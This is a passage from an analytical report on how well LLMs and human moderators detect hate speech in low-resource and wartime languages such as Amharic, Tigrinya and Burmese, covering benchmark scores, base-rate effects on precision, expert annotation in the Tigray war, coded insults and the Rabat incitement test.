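| Ibrahim and colleagues | Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Gaim and colleagues | Tigrinya | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Ng and colleagues | Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | o3 | April 2025 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Arabic and seven others | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 |

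The scores for Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya therefore all come from superseded models and are a poor guide to what an LLM could do in late 2026. None of the studies covers Sudanese Arabic, although Sudan's war began in April 2023. Algerian Arabic is not a good substitute, because the two dialects differ greatly in everyday vocabulary and insults.

GPT-5.1 is the newest model here with a hate speech score. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested it without examples on ordinary tweets labelled by native speakers. It caught most of the hate but also flagged many harmless tweets, and like the older classifiers it did particularly badly outside the European languages. Hate is rare in ordinary tweets, which lowers precision, so this result can't be compared directly with scores from balanced test sets. It does suggest that a newer model may flag too much, the opposite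 of GPT-4o's failure on the Ethiopian comments. Meta's older software also flagged too many harmless posts in Arabic.

For Burmese, the evidence concerns general ability. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of seven tasks built with native speakers, including translation, question answering and the detection of hateful posts. OpenAI's overall score rose from 51.6 with GPT-4o to 66.5 with GPT-5, which came out nine months after the version of GPT-4o tested. Google's rose from 59.2 with Gemini 2 Flash to 72.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open models improved faster from a lower base, with Meta's score rising from 23.1 with Llama 3.3 to 51.5 with Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI's largest open model, the basis for its gpt-oss-safeguard moderation model, scored only 48.7.

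One of the seven tasks was detecting Burmese hate speech, using 200 hateful and 200 harmless posts. The team kept the distorted spellings that people use to get past moderation. The scores for this task track the overall scores so closely that the column looks like a mislabelled average, and some of the Claude models' figures seem to be in the wrong columns. Errors like these would not overturn the overall trend, which is strong and consistent across companies, but the published figures don't show how well any model detects hate speech in Burmese.

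Accuracy in African languages has improved similarly. Ojo and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored more than 25 points lower in 14 African languages, including Amharic and Oromo, than in English on seven general tasks. On the same tasks, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, a score of 81 in English and 67 in the African languages, a gap of 14 points. The two papers' figures for other models don't match exactly, so the gap may have narrowed a little less than it seems. None of the seven tasks involves hate speech, and Tigrinya is not among the languages. The 2026 report came out in October but covers no models released after 2025.

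It seems very likely that a current model would beat GPT-4o on AfriHate, perhaps by enough to match the fine-tuned encoder in Amharic and Oromo, where the gap was 7 points or less. The gap in Tigrinya was larger. If native speakers agree only moderately about which Tigrinya tweets are hateful, no model can agree with all of them, however capable it is, and above a certain point a higher score mostly means that the model is better at imitating one group of labellers.

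AfriHate's test set has 747 tweets in Amharic, 759 in Oromo and 765 in Tigrinya, and measuring the improvement by running a current LLM on all of them would take an afternoon. However, the tweets and their labels have been public since early 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a high score might partly reflect memorization. The comments Ibrahim and colleagues used don't have this problem, because the platforms' terms of use prevented the team from publishing them.

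## From test scores to real feeds

In many of these tests about half the posts were hateful, but in an ordinary feed the share is usually below 1%. A system with an excellent score on a balanced test can therefore be wrong about most of the posts it flags in a real feed, even if it handles the language as well there as it did in the test.

### Why rare posts produce false alarms

Suppose people write 10 million posts a day on a platform and 0.7% of them are hateful. That makes 70,000 hateful posts and 9,930,000 harmless ones. The platform's moderation system catches 80% of the hateful posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 56,000 hateful posts and 496,500 harmless ones, so about 10% of the posts it flags are hateful (its precision).

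On a balanced test of 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts, the same system flags 800 hateful posts and 50 harmless ones, a precision of 94%. Its F1 score is 0.86 on this test and 0.18 on the feed.

In general, if p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The ratio of right flags to wrong ones shows the effect of prevalence more clearly. It equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by r/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. Only r/f depends on the system, and here it is 80/5, or 16. On the balanced test p/(1 − p) equals 1, so the system makes 16 right flags for every wrong one. The feed has 142 harmless posts for each hateful one, so the system makes about one right flag for every nine wrong ones. For half its flags to be right at the same 80% recall, it would have to flag fewer than 6 in every 1,000 harmless posts.

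GPT-4o fell far short of that even in English. Its 89% precision and 86% recall on English comments from Ethiopian videos imply a false-positive rate of about 11%. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 5%.

Calls to violence are even rarer. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that 0.29% of tweets broke Twitter's hate speech rule and 0.025% were violent hate, such as direct threats and calls to exterminate a group. If a company used the imaginary system to find only violent hate, about one flag in 250 would be correct.

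When hateful posts are rare, a model can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o judged 133 posts from the social network Bluesky with 97.7% accuracy, the same as if it had flagged nothing. Only three of the posts were hateful, too few to measure recall, and GPT-4o found one of them. Its only false alarm was a satirical post mocking Islamophobia.

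Error rates can also rise or fall between a test and a real feed. Most posts in a feed are about everyday subjects such as football or lunch, which a system should clear more easily than the heated comments in a typical test, so its false-positive rate may fall. But recall may fall too, because a test built from slurs contains the most recognisable hate. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) sampled Nigerian tweets both by keyword and at random. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword-based sample contained none of the keywords, compared with about 94% of those in the random sample.

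### A random day on Twitter

The surest way to learn how a system would perform on a feed is to test it on a random sample of that feed. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all 375 million tweets from 24 hours in September 2022. They drew random samples of 20,000 tweets from each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in total.

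Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet promoted violence against people, or directly attacked them, because of a characteristic such as gender or religion. Political affiliation counted, so "Greens are vermin" was hateful. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The later figure of 0.29% comes from the same day's tweets and is probably lower mainly because Twitter's rule did not protect political groups.

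The team measured models by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The model ranks posts from most to least likely to be hateful. At each hateful post, the researcher calculates precision, the share of posts down to that rank that are hateful, then averages those numbers. If the only three hateful posts are at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and average precision is 60%.

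Mean average precision across all models, languages and countries was 87.2% on hand-built functional tests, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of this drop comes from differences in the prevalence of hateful content, because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence. That is about 0.7% for the tweets, but well over 50% for the functional tests, where most sentences are hateful. The models did much better than chance on real tweets, but their scores were too low for automatic removal. The best model did not have both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold in any of the 12 samples.

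The table gives average precision, in percent, on the random tweets. Perspective is a free Google tool for scoring toxic comments, and the team used its score for attacks on identity.

| Language | Llama 3.1 (LLM) | Aya 23 (LLM) | Best open classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| English | 4.6 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| French | 7.3 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 37.7 |
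| German | 5.8 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 7.2 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 34.1 |
| Turkish | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

The best model in each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across the other three. English did no better than Arabic, although English has far more labelled data than any other language.

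#### Where the mistakes came from

The largest source of false alarms was tweets that were offensive but attacked no protected group. These were 2.5 times as common as hateful tweets in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model in each sample ranked highest. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

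Models also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech to question it, and replies that might have been hateful but couldn't be judged without the tweet they answered. In the Nigerian study, a classifier trained on American posts gave high hate scores to the Hausa for "how are you" because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. A mistake like that would barely change the score on a balanced test, but on a platform it could lead to thousands of greetings being flagged each day.

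The hate that models missed was disproportionately political, and often ambiguous enough that annotators disagreed. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate. Across the 12 samples, models did better where the groups covered by academic datasets matched the groups people were attacking (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. Twelve samples are not many, but the result fits the poor English scores. It also suggests that a Tigrinya dataset from before a war may help less than its size implies if the war changes who is under attack.

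#### How far the results reach

The study tested two small LLMs from 2024, each with 8 billion parameters, using only one instruction, so their poor scores provide little evidence about current models. Each sample contained few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, which makes its scores imprecise. None of the eight languages is among the least resourced, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test in Amharic, Tigrinya or Burmese.

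The Nigerian study comes closest to a low-resource setting, although 77% of its tweets were in English. Only 49 of its 30,000 random tweets (0.16%) were hateful. The best classifiers, trained on Nigerian tweets, had an average precision of about 34% on the random tweets and 83% to 90% on the less representative test sets. GPT-3.5's average precision was 60% on the set of tweets that classifiers had scored highly and 3% on the random ones.

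### A repeat with a stronger model

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by most of the same researchers, tests GPT-5.1 on a larger sample of that day's tweets. Like the hypothetical system, GPT-5.1 had high recall and very low precision, which is some evidence that the problem is not limited to the small models of 2024.

GPT-5.1's result on these tweets is weaker evidence than it looks. The instruction told the model that hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", while the annotators were applying Twitter's narrower rule, so the instruction may have caused some of the false alarms. The model also had to answer 1 or 0, so the team could not rank tweets by its confidence or raise the threshold. A stricter instruction and a confidence score might have improved precision considerably. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but nobody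 appears to have run them on these tweets.

A company can get high precision by removing only the posts it is surest about. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, across all languages and apparently all rules. It doesn't give recall, so Meta could still be missing most hate speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter. Almost any cautious system would do well on that measure, because rule-breaking posts are rare. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of all content, so even if every removal had been a mistake, the share wrongly removed would have been under 1%.

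### How much people would have to read

A model that is too imprecise to delete posts by itself can still rank posts for human review. In HateDay, reviewers who read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would have caught only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Reading the top 10% would have caught 70% to 90% in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. Even at 10%, reviewers would mostly read harmless posts. If 0.7% of tweets were hateful and the top 10% contained 80% of them, about one in 18 tweets reviewed would be hateful.

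Ten percent of a day's tweets was 5.1 million in English and 19,300 in Kenya. If each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, having one person check each of those tweets would take about 6,400 reviewers for English and 24 for Kenya. In Nigeria, where the locally trained classifier ranked tweets well, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reading 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hateful ones. That would take a dozen reviewers, and catching 76% would take ten times as many.

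These numbers weaken the argument that small languages are too expensive to moderate. People might need to review the same percentage of posts in a Tigrinya feed as in an English one, or a higher percentage if the model is worse, but the Tigrinya feed is much smaller, so the wages would be modest for a company of Meta's size. Finding and keeping enough Tigrinya speakers is probably the harder part.

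The later study simulated moderation on Twitter with the number of moderators the company reported for each language in 2023. It assumed that three people would read each tweet, and ranked tweets by their hate score and by how many people had reacted to them within ten minutes. Averaged over six languages, this staffing would have prevented about a quarter of early engagement with hateful tweets. People using Twitter in English, French or German would have had meaningful protection, but those using it in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese would have had almost none. Preventing 80% of that engagement in all eight languages would have taken about 21,700 moderators, or 7,200 if only one person read each tweet.

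Ranking posts by reach saves a lot of work because a few posts get most of the attention. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, and 11% of hateful tweets accounted for 80% of the reactions. In a war, though, reach is an imperfect measure of danger, because a post that gives a man's name and address can get him killed even if only a few people read it.

### What a war does to the feed

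The best peacetime figure for hate speech in Ethiopia comes from the University of Oxford's *Mechachal* (2015), an analysis of more than 13,000 statements on Ethiopian Facebook pages around that year's election. Researchers classed 0.4% as hate speech and a further 0.3% as dangerous speech. According to *Mapping online hate speech*, the university's summary of the project, the sample covered only profiles, pages and groups with at least 100 followers or members. No comparable measurement seems to exist for the war that began five years later.

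Hate speech appears to surge with violence. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (2018) compared posts on Twitter and Reddit after terrorist attacks in Western countries with an estimate of what people would have posted without the attacks. It found that attacks tended to increase hate speech, particularly messages advocating violence. *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (2026) cites earlier work showing that antisemitic content rises during military operations in Gaza.

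In October 2023, Instagram comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. This figure measures the volume of comments. JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023) reports that Meta removed or labelled more than 795,000 Hebrew and Arabic items in three days that month. That number depends on how aggressively Meta's software moderated content as well as on what people wrote.

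If people write five times as many posts but the prevalence of hateful posts stays the same, precision doesn't change, and reviewers have five times as many flags to read. If prevalence rises too, precision improves. The table extends the invented example to a surge in which volume rises fivefold and prevalence reaches 3%. In the last column, the system also makes more mistakes.

| | Ordinary day | Surge | Surge with more errors |
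|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Hateful posts | 70,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Hateful posts caught | 56,000 | 1.2 million | 900,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 496,500 | 2.4 million | 4.9 million |
| Precision | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| Hateful posts missed | 14,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
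| Reviewers needed to read every flag | 690 | 4,530 | 7,190 |

Even if error rates stay the same, the surge produces 21 times as many missed posts. A platform with 700 reviewers could read every flagged post on the ordinary day but only about 15% of them during the surge, and it can't recruit and train thousands of speakers of one language within a week.

The last column is probably more realistic. People under attack curse the soldiers, quote threats and argue furiously, so they post more of the offensive and quoted material that models already mistake for hate. Recall is also likely to fall when new insults appear. How much false positives or recall change in a real war is unknown, because measuring this would require random samples from before and during the fighting.

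A surge in hateful comments gives a company a statistical reason to lower its thresholds. Suppose that in peacetime, when a model rates comments 25% likely to be hateful, a quarter of them are. If prevalence then rises from 0.7% to 3% and nothing else changes, the odds that any given comment is hateful rise by a factor of about 4.4, and 59% of the comments with that score are now hateful. During a surge, a threshold that seems low can therefore still select comments that are mostly hateful.

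A rise in hate speech is a doubtful justification for Meta's settings in October 2023. According to the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, the company first cut the threshold for Instagram comments to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, then to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone. On statistical grounds, the second cut would make sense only if hate had risen more steeply in Palestinian comments than in the others, and Meta does not appear to have published evidence that it had. Lower thresholds also stop being justified as hate becomes less common. PBS reported that Meta had still not restored its thresholds by 11 December, two months after the attack.

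## Coded words, dialects and local knowledge

Counting missed posts and false alarms requires somebody who can tell which posts are hateful. In a war, this can take knowledge that isn't in the text and that even fluent speakers sometimes lack.

### What the words leave out

When Muhammad and colleagues searched Twitter for Hausa insults and controversial words, most of the tweets they found were harmless, because many of the keywords mean different things in different places. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A system that receives only the text has no reliable information about where the writer lives or whom he is addressing, although the platform can often make a reasonable guess.

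Some insults are ordinary words used with a hostile meaning. A Tamil specialist told Shahid and colleagues that people in India use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burqa. Coded words also change over time. According to a Swahili specialist, people spreading hatred at Kenya's 2022 election had switched from *madoadoa* ("spots"), used in 2007–08, to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), a phrase from a popular song. A list of banned words from the earlier election would have missed the new phrase, and adding it would have flagged everyone quoting the song. A Code for Africa (2025) report on TikTok and Ethiopia's elections describes posts that call Oromo people illegal settlers. The label denies them any right to live where they do, but it could be mistaken for part of a planning dispute.

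The meaning of other posts depends on history. *The Ethnic Cleansing Policy in Western Tigray since November 2020* (Labzae, 2024) traces the Amharic word *fanno*, which once meant the armed peasants who accompanied imperial armies. Youth groups adopted the name in 2016, and by the start of the war in Tigray it meant armed Amhara fighters. A post saying that the *fanno* are coming might have been about a history play in 2015 but a threat in November 2020. One Nigerian tweet in AfriHate reads, "Now that he is dead, do you have your Biafra?" Biafra was the mainly Igbo state that broke away in 1967 and lost the war that followed. The labellers marked the tweet abusive rather than hateful, but a reader who knows the history could take it as a taunt aimed at Igbo people generally.

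Names can identify a target too. Suppose someone posts the names of three shopkeepers, Hagos, Kiros and Haftom, and asks why their shops are still open. The post mentions no ethnic group, but many Ethiopians would recognise the names as Tigrayan.

Irony can reverse the meaning of a post without changing a word. For *From Detection to Counterspeech*, Chala (2026) interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and counter-speakers (people who publicly answer hate speech). They said AI tools failed on sarcasm, slogans, coded language and religious phrases. One showed how Facebook had translated an Oromo post so badly that an English reader couldn't tell whether it attacked a group, defended it or reported on it.

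Chala also tested three classifiers, none of them an LLM, on 838 posts in Amharic and Oromo. Google's Perspective could process neither language. When people translated the posts into English, it caught 52 of the 502 hateful posts it scored. The best classifier on Amharic, an AfroXLMR model fine-tuned on AfriHate, missed 36% of the hateful posts. It also flagged 20 harmless posts, 17 of which were counterspeech, whose writers tend to repeat the words they object to.

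Chala calls wrongful flagging comparatively rare because the classifiers' precision was high, but high precision is easy to achieve when 70% of the posts are hateful, as they were in the Amharic data. The AfroXLMR model flagged 20 of 139 harmless posts, or 14%. At a similar rate in an ordinary feed, where hateful posts are much rarer, most of the posts it flagged would be harmless, and much of the harm would fall on people who argue against hatred.

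### Seven experts and 340 posts

The closest study of this problem in a war is *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025), from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The researchers worked with seven people who knew the Tigray war well. The group was fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. Its members were activists, journalists and a former content moderator, according to *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026), an essay by the study's lead author.

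The team used keywords to collect 5.5 million Twitter posts about the war. Over four months, the seven experts labelled 340 of them, using rules based on the platform's policies. They initially disagreed on 71% of the posts, and on 40% after five meetings to discuss their disagreements.

Fairly reliable judges could produce a disagreement rate of 71%. If seven people each choose the usual label 84% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will dissent on about 70% of posts. How alarming the figure is depends on how many people judged each post and whether one dissenter counted as a disagreement. The later rate of 40% is harder to dismiss, since by then the group had spent months learning how the others read the posts.

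Agreement between annotators varies widely in other studies of Amharic. Ayele, Yimam and Biemann (2022) got an agreement score of 0.34 from crowdworkers who labeled 5,267 tweets. AfriHate's trained native speakers reached 0.63. Chala reports 0.97 for two coders, but left 113 of the original 951 posts out of the test, including those that didn't fit a yes-or-no decision. The studies used different posts and sometimes different statistics, but a high score may still be partly due to researchers dropping the hard cases, which are the ones that matter here.

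#### What settled the hard cases

One Amharic post said "Clean the cockroaches". According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia*, which quotes the paper at length, readers could recognise it as genocidal only if they knew that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. Two annotators who knew the language and the culture reviewed the post. One had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout, had not been reading the platform, and missed the meaning. The other, who lived abroad and had spent the war archiving hateful posts, recognised it quickly.

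Annotators also disagreed about a post containing the word *woyane*, which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Eritreans use it for the TPLF, the party that governed Tigray, but Tigrayans do not. During the war, the government and its allies often used the Amharic form to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. The annotators discovered these differences only when they discussed why their labels differed. How a moderator interprets the word can determine whether a post breaks a platform's rules, which generally allow attacks on a party but forbid attacks on an ethnic group.

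Annotators needed to know about local events to classify a post with the hashtag #FakeAxumMassacre. They classed it as denial of a violent event because survivors had described the massacre in the town of Axum, and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had corroborated it. No single annotator could have replaced the group, since *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the journalists were better at identifying falsehoods and the activists at identifying slurs.

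The labels that annotators agreed on after discussion differed from the majority vote in 51% of cases. This is a strong argument against deciding by majority, as the commercial moderators in the study did, because the members of the largest ethnic group then win whether or not they are right. It doesn't prove that the discussed labels were better, since sometimes one annotator persuaded the others and could have been wrong.

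The choice of experts matters for the same reason. DAIR describes the war as a genocide of Tigrayans, and several of its experts were activists. Abbink, an Ethiopia scholar at Leiden University, sees the TPLF and its sympathisers as the main source of online disinformation about the war, and the government as a later and lesser source. Seven experts who shared his view might have labelled some posts about disputed events differently, though they would have had much less room to disagree about the use of "cockroaches".

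#### What commercial moderators could do with such knowledge

DAIR's researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators who moderated African content for an outsourcing company, including some who had handled posts from Ethiopia. The company tested applicants' language skills and asked them about public figures and current affairs, which anyone could look up. Because the company was short of staff, moderators often judged posts in languages or dialects they did not know.

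The study recommends that companies stop punishing moderators whose accuracy falls below the standard twice in a row, because the penalties discourage knowledgeable moderators from disagreeing. One quality analyst told the researchers, "We turn [moderators] into robots". If accuracy means matching the label that a superior expects, the only person on a shift who understands *woyane* loses marks for labelling it correctly when the superior expects a different label.

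### Data, design and investment

Similar complaints come from regions that were not at war. For *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, spent 18 months comparing moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. The team surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company staff and activists. Elswah also worked with Shahid on the interviews with 22 specialists in these four languages, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were unconnected.

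Moderators told CDT that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which is 29 to 41 seconds each over eight hours. DAIR's experts labelled 55 posts a week in no more than an hour, or about a minute each. The bigger difference was that DAIR's experts met afterwards and the commercial moderators didn't.

#### What the specialists blame on data

The specialists agreed that labelled examples are scarce, especially in dialects and in mixtures of languages, and added that much of the available text is poorly suited to moderating online comments. Quechua researchers complained that companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate tended to use outdated forms of Sheng, a fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English that young people speak.

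#### What they blame on design

Other problems would remain even with more data. Some software reduces words to their roots before classifying them, which can turn a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout". Perspective applied American standards in Africa, where "fat" can be a compliment and Kenyans may find "dawg" disrespectful. Posts used for training also usually have one correct label each, so the labels don't show that *aboki* can be read differently in the north and the south.

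Written rules can also miss local insults. Former Quechua moderators worked from a policy that the company had written in English and translated into Spanish. Some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent, so the policy did not cover them and they stayed up.

TikTok tries to adapt its rules to each region. It allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, but removed the same content from Tanzania. Moderators told CDT that they often forgot which interpretation applied where. An LLM should make this mistake much less often, since it can receive the right version of the rule with every post. But a company that adapts its rules to local norms can end up enforcing a government's wishes, as some Tamil users suspected.

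#### What they blame on investment

Companies chose how many moderators to hire and whom. CDT found that outsourcing firms in East Africa mostly hired people from the country where the office was, to avoid visa problems, so Kenyans moderated most of the Tanzanian content. Tunisian moderators could receive posts from the Gulf. In the Tamil case, some moderators reviewed posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. A company representative said that reviewers sometimes received Quechua posts machine-translated into Spanish. All of these moderators would have been no better able to recognise local coded words than the English reader of "kettles".

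Complaints from moderators and specialists partly reflect their own interests, since researchers who build datasets want companies to pay for that work. Much of the technical criticism also concerns older models. For instance, an LLM doesn't need software to reduce words to their roots, though poor tokenization is still a problem.

Chala's results for Oromo suggest that data and investment are hard to separate. The AfroXLMR model's F1 was 0.75 in Amharic and 0.29 in Oromo, where it caught only 45 of 266 hateful posts. Chala attributes the drop to a lack of data, but AfriHate, which Chala says has no Oromo training examples, includes about 5,000 labelled Oromo tweets. A model trained on all of AfriHate's languages scored better in Oromo than in Amharic on AfriHate's own test. The model Chala tested failed in Oromo because its training left out examples that were free to download. CDT's interviewees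 similarly accuse companies of neglecting available data, saying that few seem to use the slur lists and labelled datasets that local researchers publish.

### Speech, video and memes

Platforms check videos largely through text, using captions, subtitles and transcripts, according to Shahid and colleagues. This adds a step at which meaning can be lost. Suppose speech-recognition software transcribes the decisive word of a threat correctly 70% of the time, and the classifier catches 80% of threats when that word is right and none when it is wrong. The system then catches 56% of threats. If the platform also translates the transcript into English, and the translation preserves the threat 80% of the time, the total drops to about 45%.

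Speech-recognition errors probably affect the words moderators most need to catch. The software chooses among similar sounds partly by which words are likely to occur together, so it tends to replace a nickname coined last month with a common word that sounds like it. Background noise, a strong dialect or switching between languages makes this worse.

For some languages there may be no transcript. A Quechua musician told CDT that captions were not available for the videos they uploaded. A user who asked for better automatic captions in Tamil learned that this wasn't a priority for the US company involved. Several newer models can process sound and images directly, without a transcript, which preserves the tone of voice, often the only sign of irony. But recorded speech in Tigrinya is even scarcer than text, and a reviewer may find it harder to check a model's judgment without a transcript.

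Images can carry a message without hateful words. Tamil users told CDT that they crop or blur symbols of the Sri Lankan civil war to get past filters, and many Arabic speakers post a watermelon emoji in place of the Palestinian flag. Users in both languages were mostly trying to discuss politics without losing their accounts. A model that detects these disguised symbols would help a platform catch people who hide threats in the same way, but it would also expose everyone else to any mistakes the platform makes in moderating political posts.

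Sometimes an image is dangerous only because of the claim that accompanies it. In Ethiopia, people have reused years-old photographs to exaggerate battlefield gains, according to the Reuters Institute's *In Ethiopia, fact-checking can be a matter of life and death*. Recognising this requires searching for the original photograph, and knowing Amharic does not help. *Multilingual Misinformation Pathways in Ethiopia* (Aynalem, 2026) found that people also forward screenshots of posts between Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali speakers. Software that reads only the caption misses the text in the screenshot.

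Moderators cannot check most voice notes. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can open them, and the company can examine a voice note only if someone in the chat reports it.

### Telling a model what it doesn't know

Newer LLMs probably know more about coded language than older software did. DAIR's archivist recognised the cockroach post after months of reading others like it, and the web text used to train a model after the war may include many such posts too. It is much less clear how much of this knowledge a model can apply in a conflict language. GPT-4o, now an old model, missed most of the hateful comments on Ethiopian videos, and the rising scores in Burmese measure general ability. Chala's interviewees, who spoke between November 2025 and June 2026, used AI tools to sort and translate posts and to draft replies. One of them, who runs a Facebook page that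 counters misinformation, said, "I do not trust them with final meaning."

Testing a model on well-known examples shows little about whether it can recognise new ones. *Madoadoa*, the cockroach post and *aboki* all appear in published papers, so a recent model may recognise them because they were in its training data. A convincing test would use insults coined after the model's training ended, since moderators face such insults in a new war.

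Failing that, a company can include local knowledge in the model's instructions. Some evidence suggests that context helps. Both commercial models did better on the Tigrinya abuse test when they also received a description of the video, and GPT-4o did better on AfriHate with worked examples. Neither experiment included explanations of local terms, so the results are only indirect evidence that a glossary would work.

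A glossary would at least be cheap to try. Muhammad and colleagues published the words they used to find tweets, including 88 hateful and 74 abusive ones for Amharic. At about 50 tokens each, explanations of all 162 would add roughly 8,000 tokens to the instruction, several times the length of a typical rule. To save money, the company could include only the entries for words that appear in the post, but it would then miss deliberately misspelled words.

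Researchers have more often used such lists to collect training data. In *The Rhetoric of Atrocity*, Bedemariam (2026) used a list of ethnic slurs and conflict terms to gather tweets about Tigray, then fine-tuned a classifier to sort them into ten categories based on the law on atrocity speech. A classifier trained this way has the same gaps as the list.

Word lists can mislead an LLM as well. If the entry for *aboki* describes it only as an insult, the model will flag northerners greeting their friends. The entry needs to cover who uses the word, about whom, where, and when it is harmless. Even good entries would solve only part of the problem, since most hateful posts in an ordinary feed may contain no listed word, as in the random sample of Nigerian tweets.

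Background notes about the conflict could help with more posts by listing recent massacres, disputed towns, current nicknames and the groups under attack. A sentence saying that government supporters call Tigrayans cockroaches would have been enough for DAIR's annotator to understand the post. *Woyane* is harder because a note could only list its different meanings, and the model would still need to know whether the writer was Eritrean, Tigrayan or Amhara. A platform could supply the account's location and language, but this would reduce privacy somewhat, and the model might judge people by where they live.

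Such notes would also give a small group of experts much more influence. When DAIR's seven annotators discussed a post, they settled the label for that post. If they had written down what they learned, an LLM could have applied their explanation to millions of posts the same day. A mistake would spread just as fast, and a note on *woyane* by a government supporter would differ from one by a Tigrayan activist, so the company would need both to take part. It would also have to pay people to keep the notes current for as long as the war lasts. When a Quechua linguist who spoke to Shahid and colleagues contacted Google about building better language data, the company proposed that the linguist's group volunteer.

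## Judging incitement and escalation

Whether a post is incitement depends partly on what its readers are likely to do, so understanding every word is not enough to judge it. A moderator who can read a call to gather in the square on Sunday still has to guess whether anyone will bring a weapon. International lawyers wrote a test for courts to use in judging incitement, and the Oversight Board now uses it to review Meta's decisions in wars.

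### The Rabat test

In October 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which advises states on applying the treaty ban on incitement. The plan, published in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), proposes six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime. A statement has to meet all six, according to Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022). Because deleting a post is not a criminal penalty, the Board weighs the factors rather than requiring all six.

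Of the factors used to judge incitement, a model can assess only content and form from the post itself. This factor covers how direct and provocative the words are, as well as the writer's style and arguments. How well a model can assess these depends on how well it processes the language.

The platform could give the model some of the information it needs to judge two other factors, speaker and extent. For the speaker, it has the account's name, follower count and verification badge, but the test concerns the person's standing with the audience, which these may not show. An account with 200 followers may belong to a priest or a militia commander's brother. For extent, the platform can count views and shares, but someone must predict them for a new post. Extent also includes whether the audience has the means to act, and platforms have no records of who owns weapons.

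Context means the social and political situation when a statement was made. People can give a model this context by writing background notes and updating them as the fighting moves.

The test for incitement requires that the speaker intend to stir up hatred, so negligence or recklessness is not enough. A court can question the speaker and read their messages, but a model, like a human reviewer, has to infer intent from the post and perhaps from earlier ones.

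Assessing likelihood, including imminence, requires a forecast. Speech can be incitement even if no violence follows, but there must be a reasonable probability that it would cause violence fairly directly. Platforms rarely learn what happened after a post, so they have hardly any examples for training a model to make this forecast.

### One post in two towns

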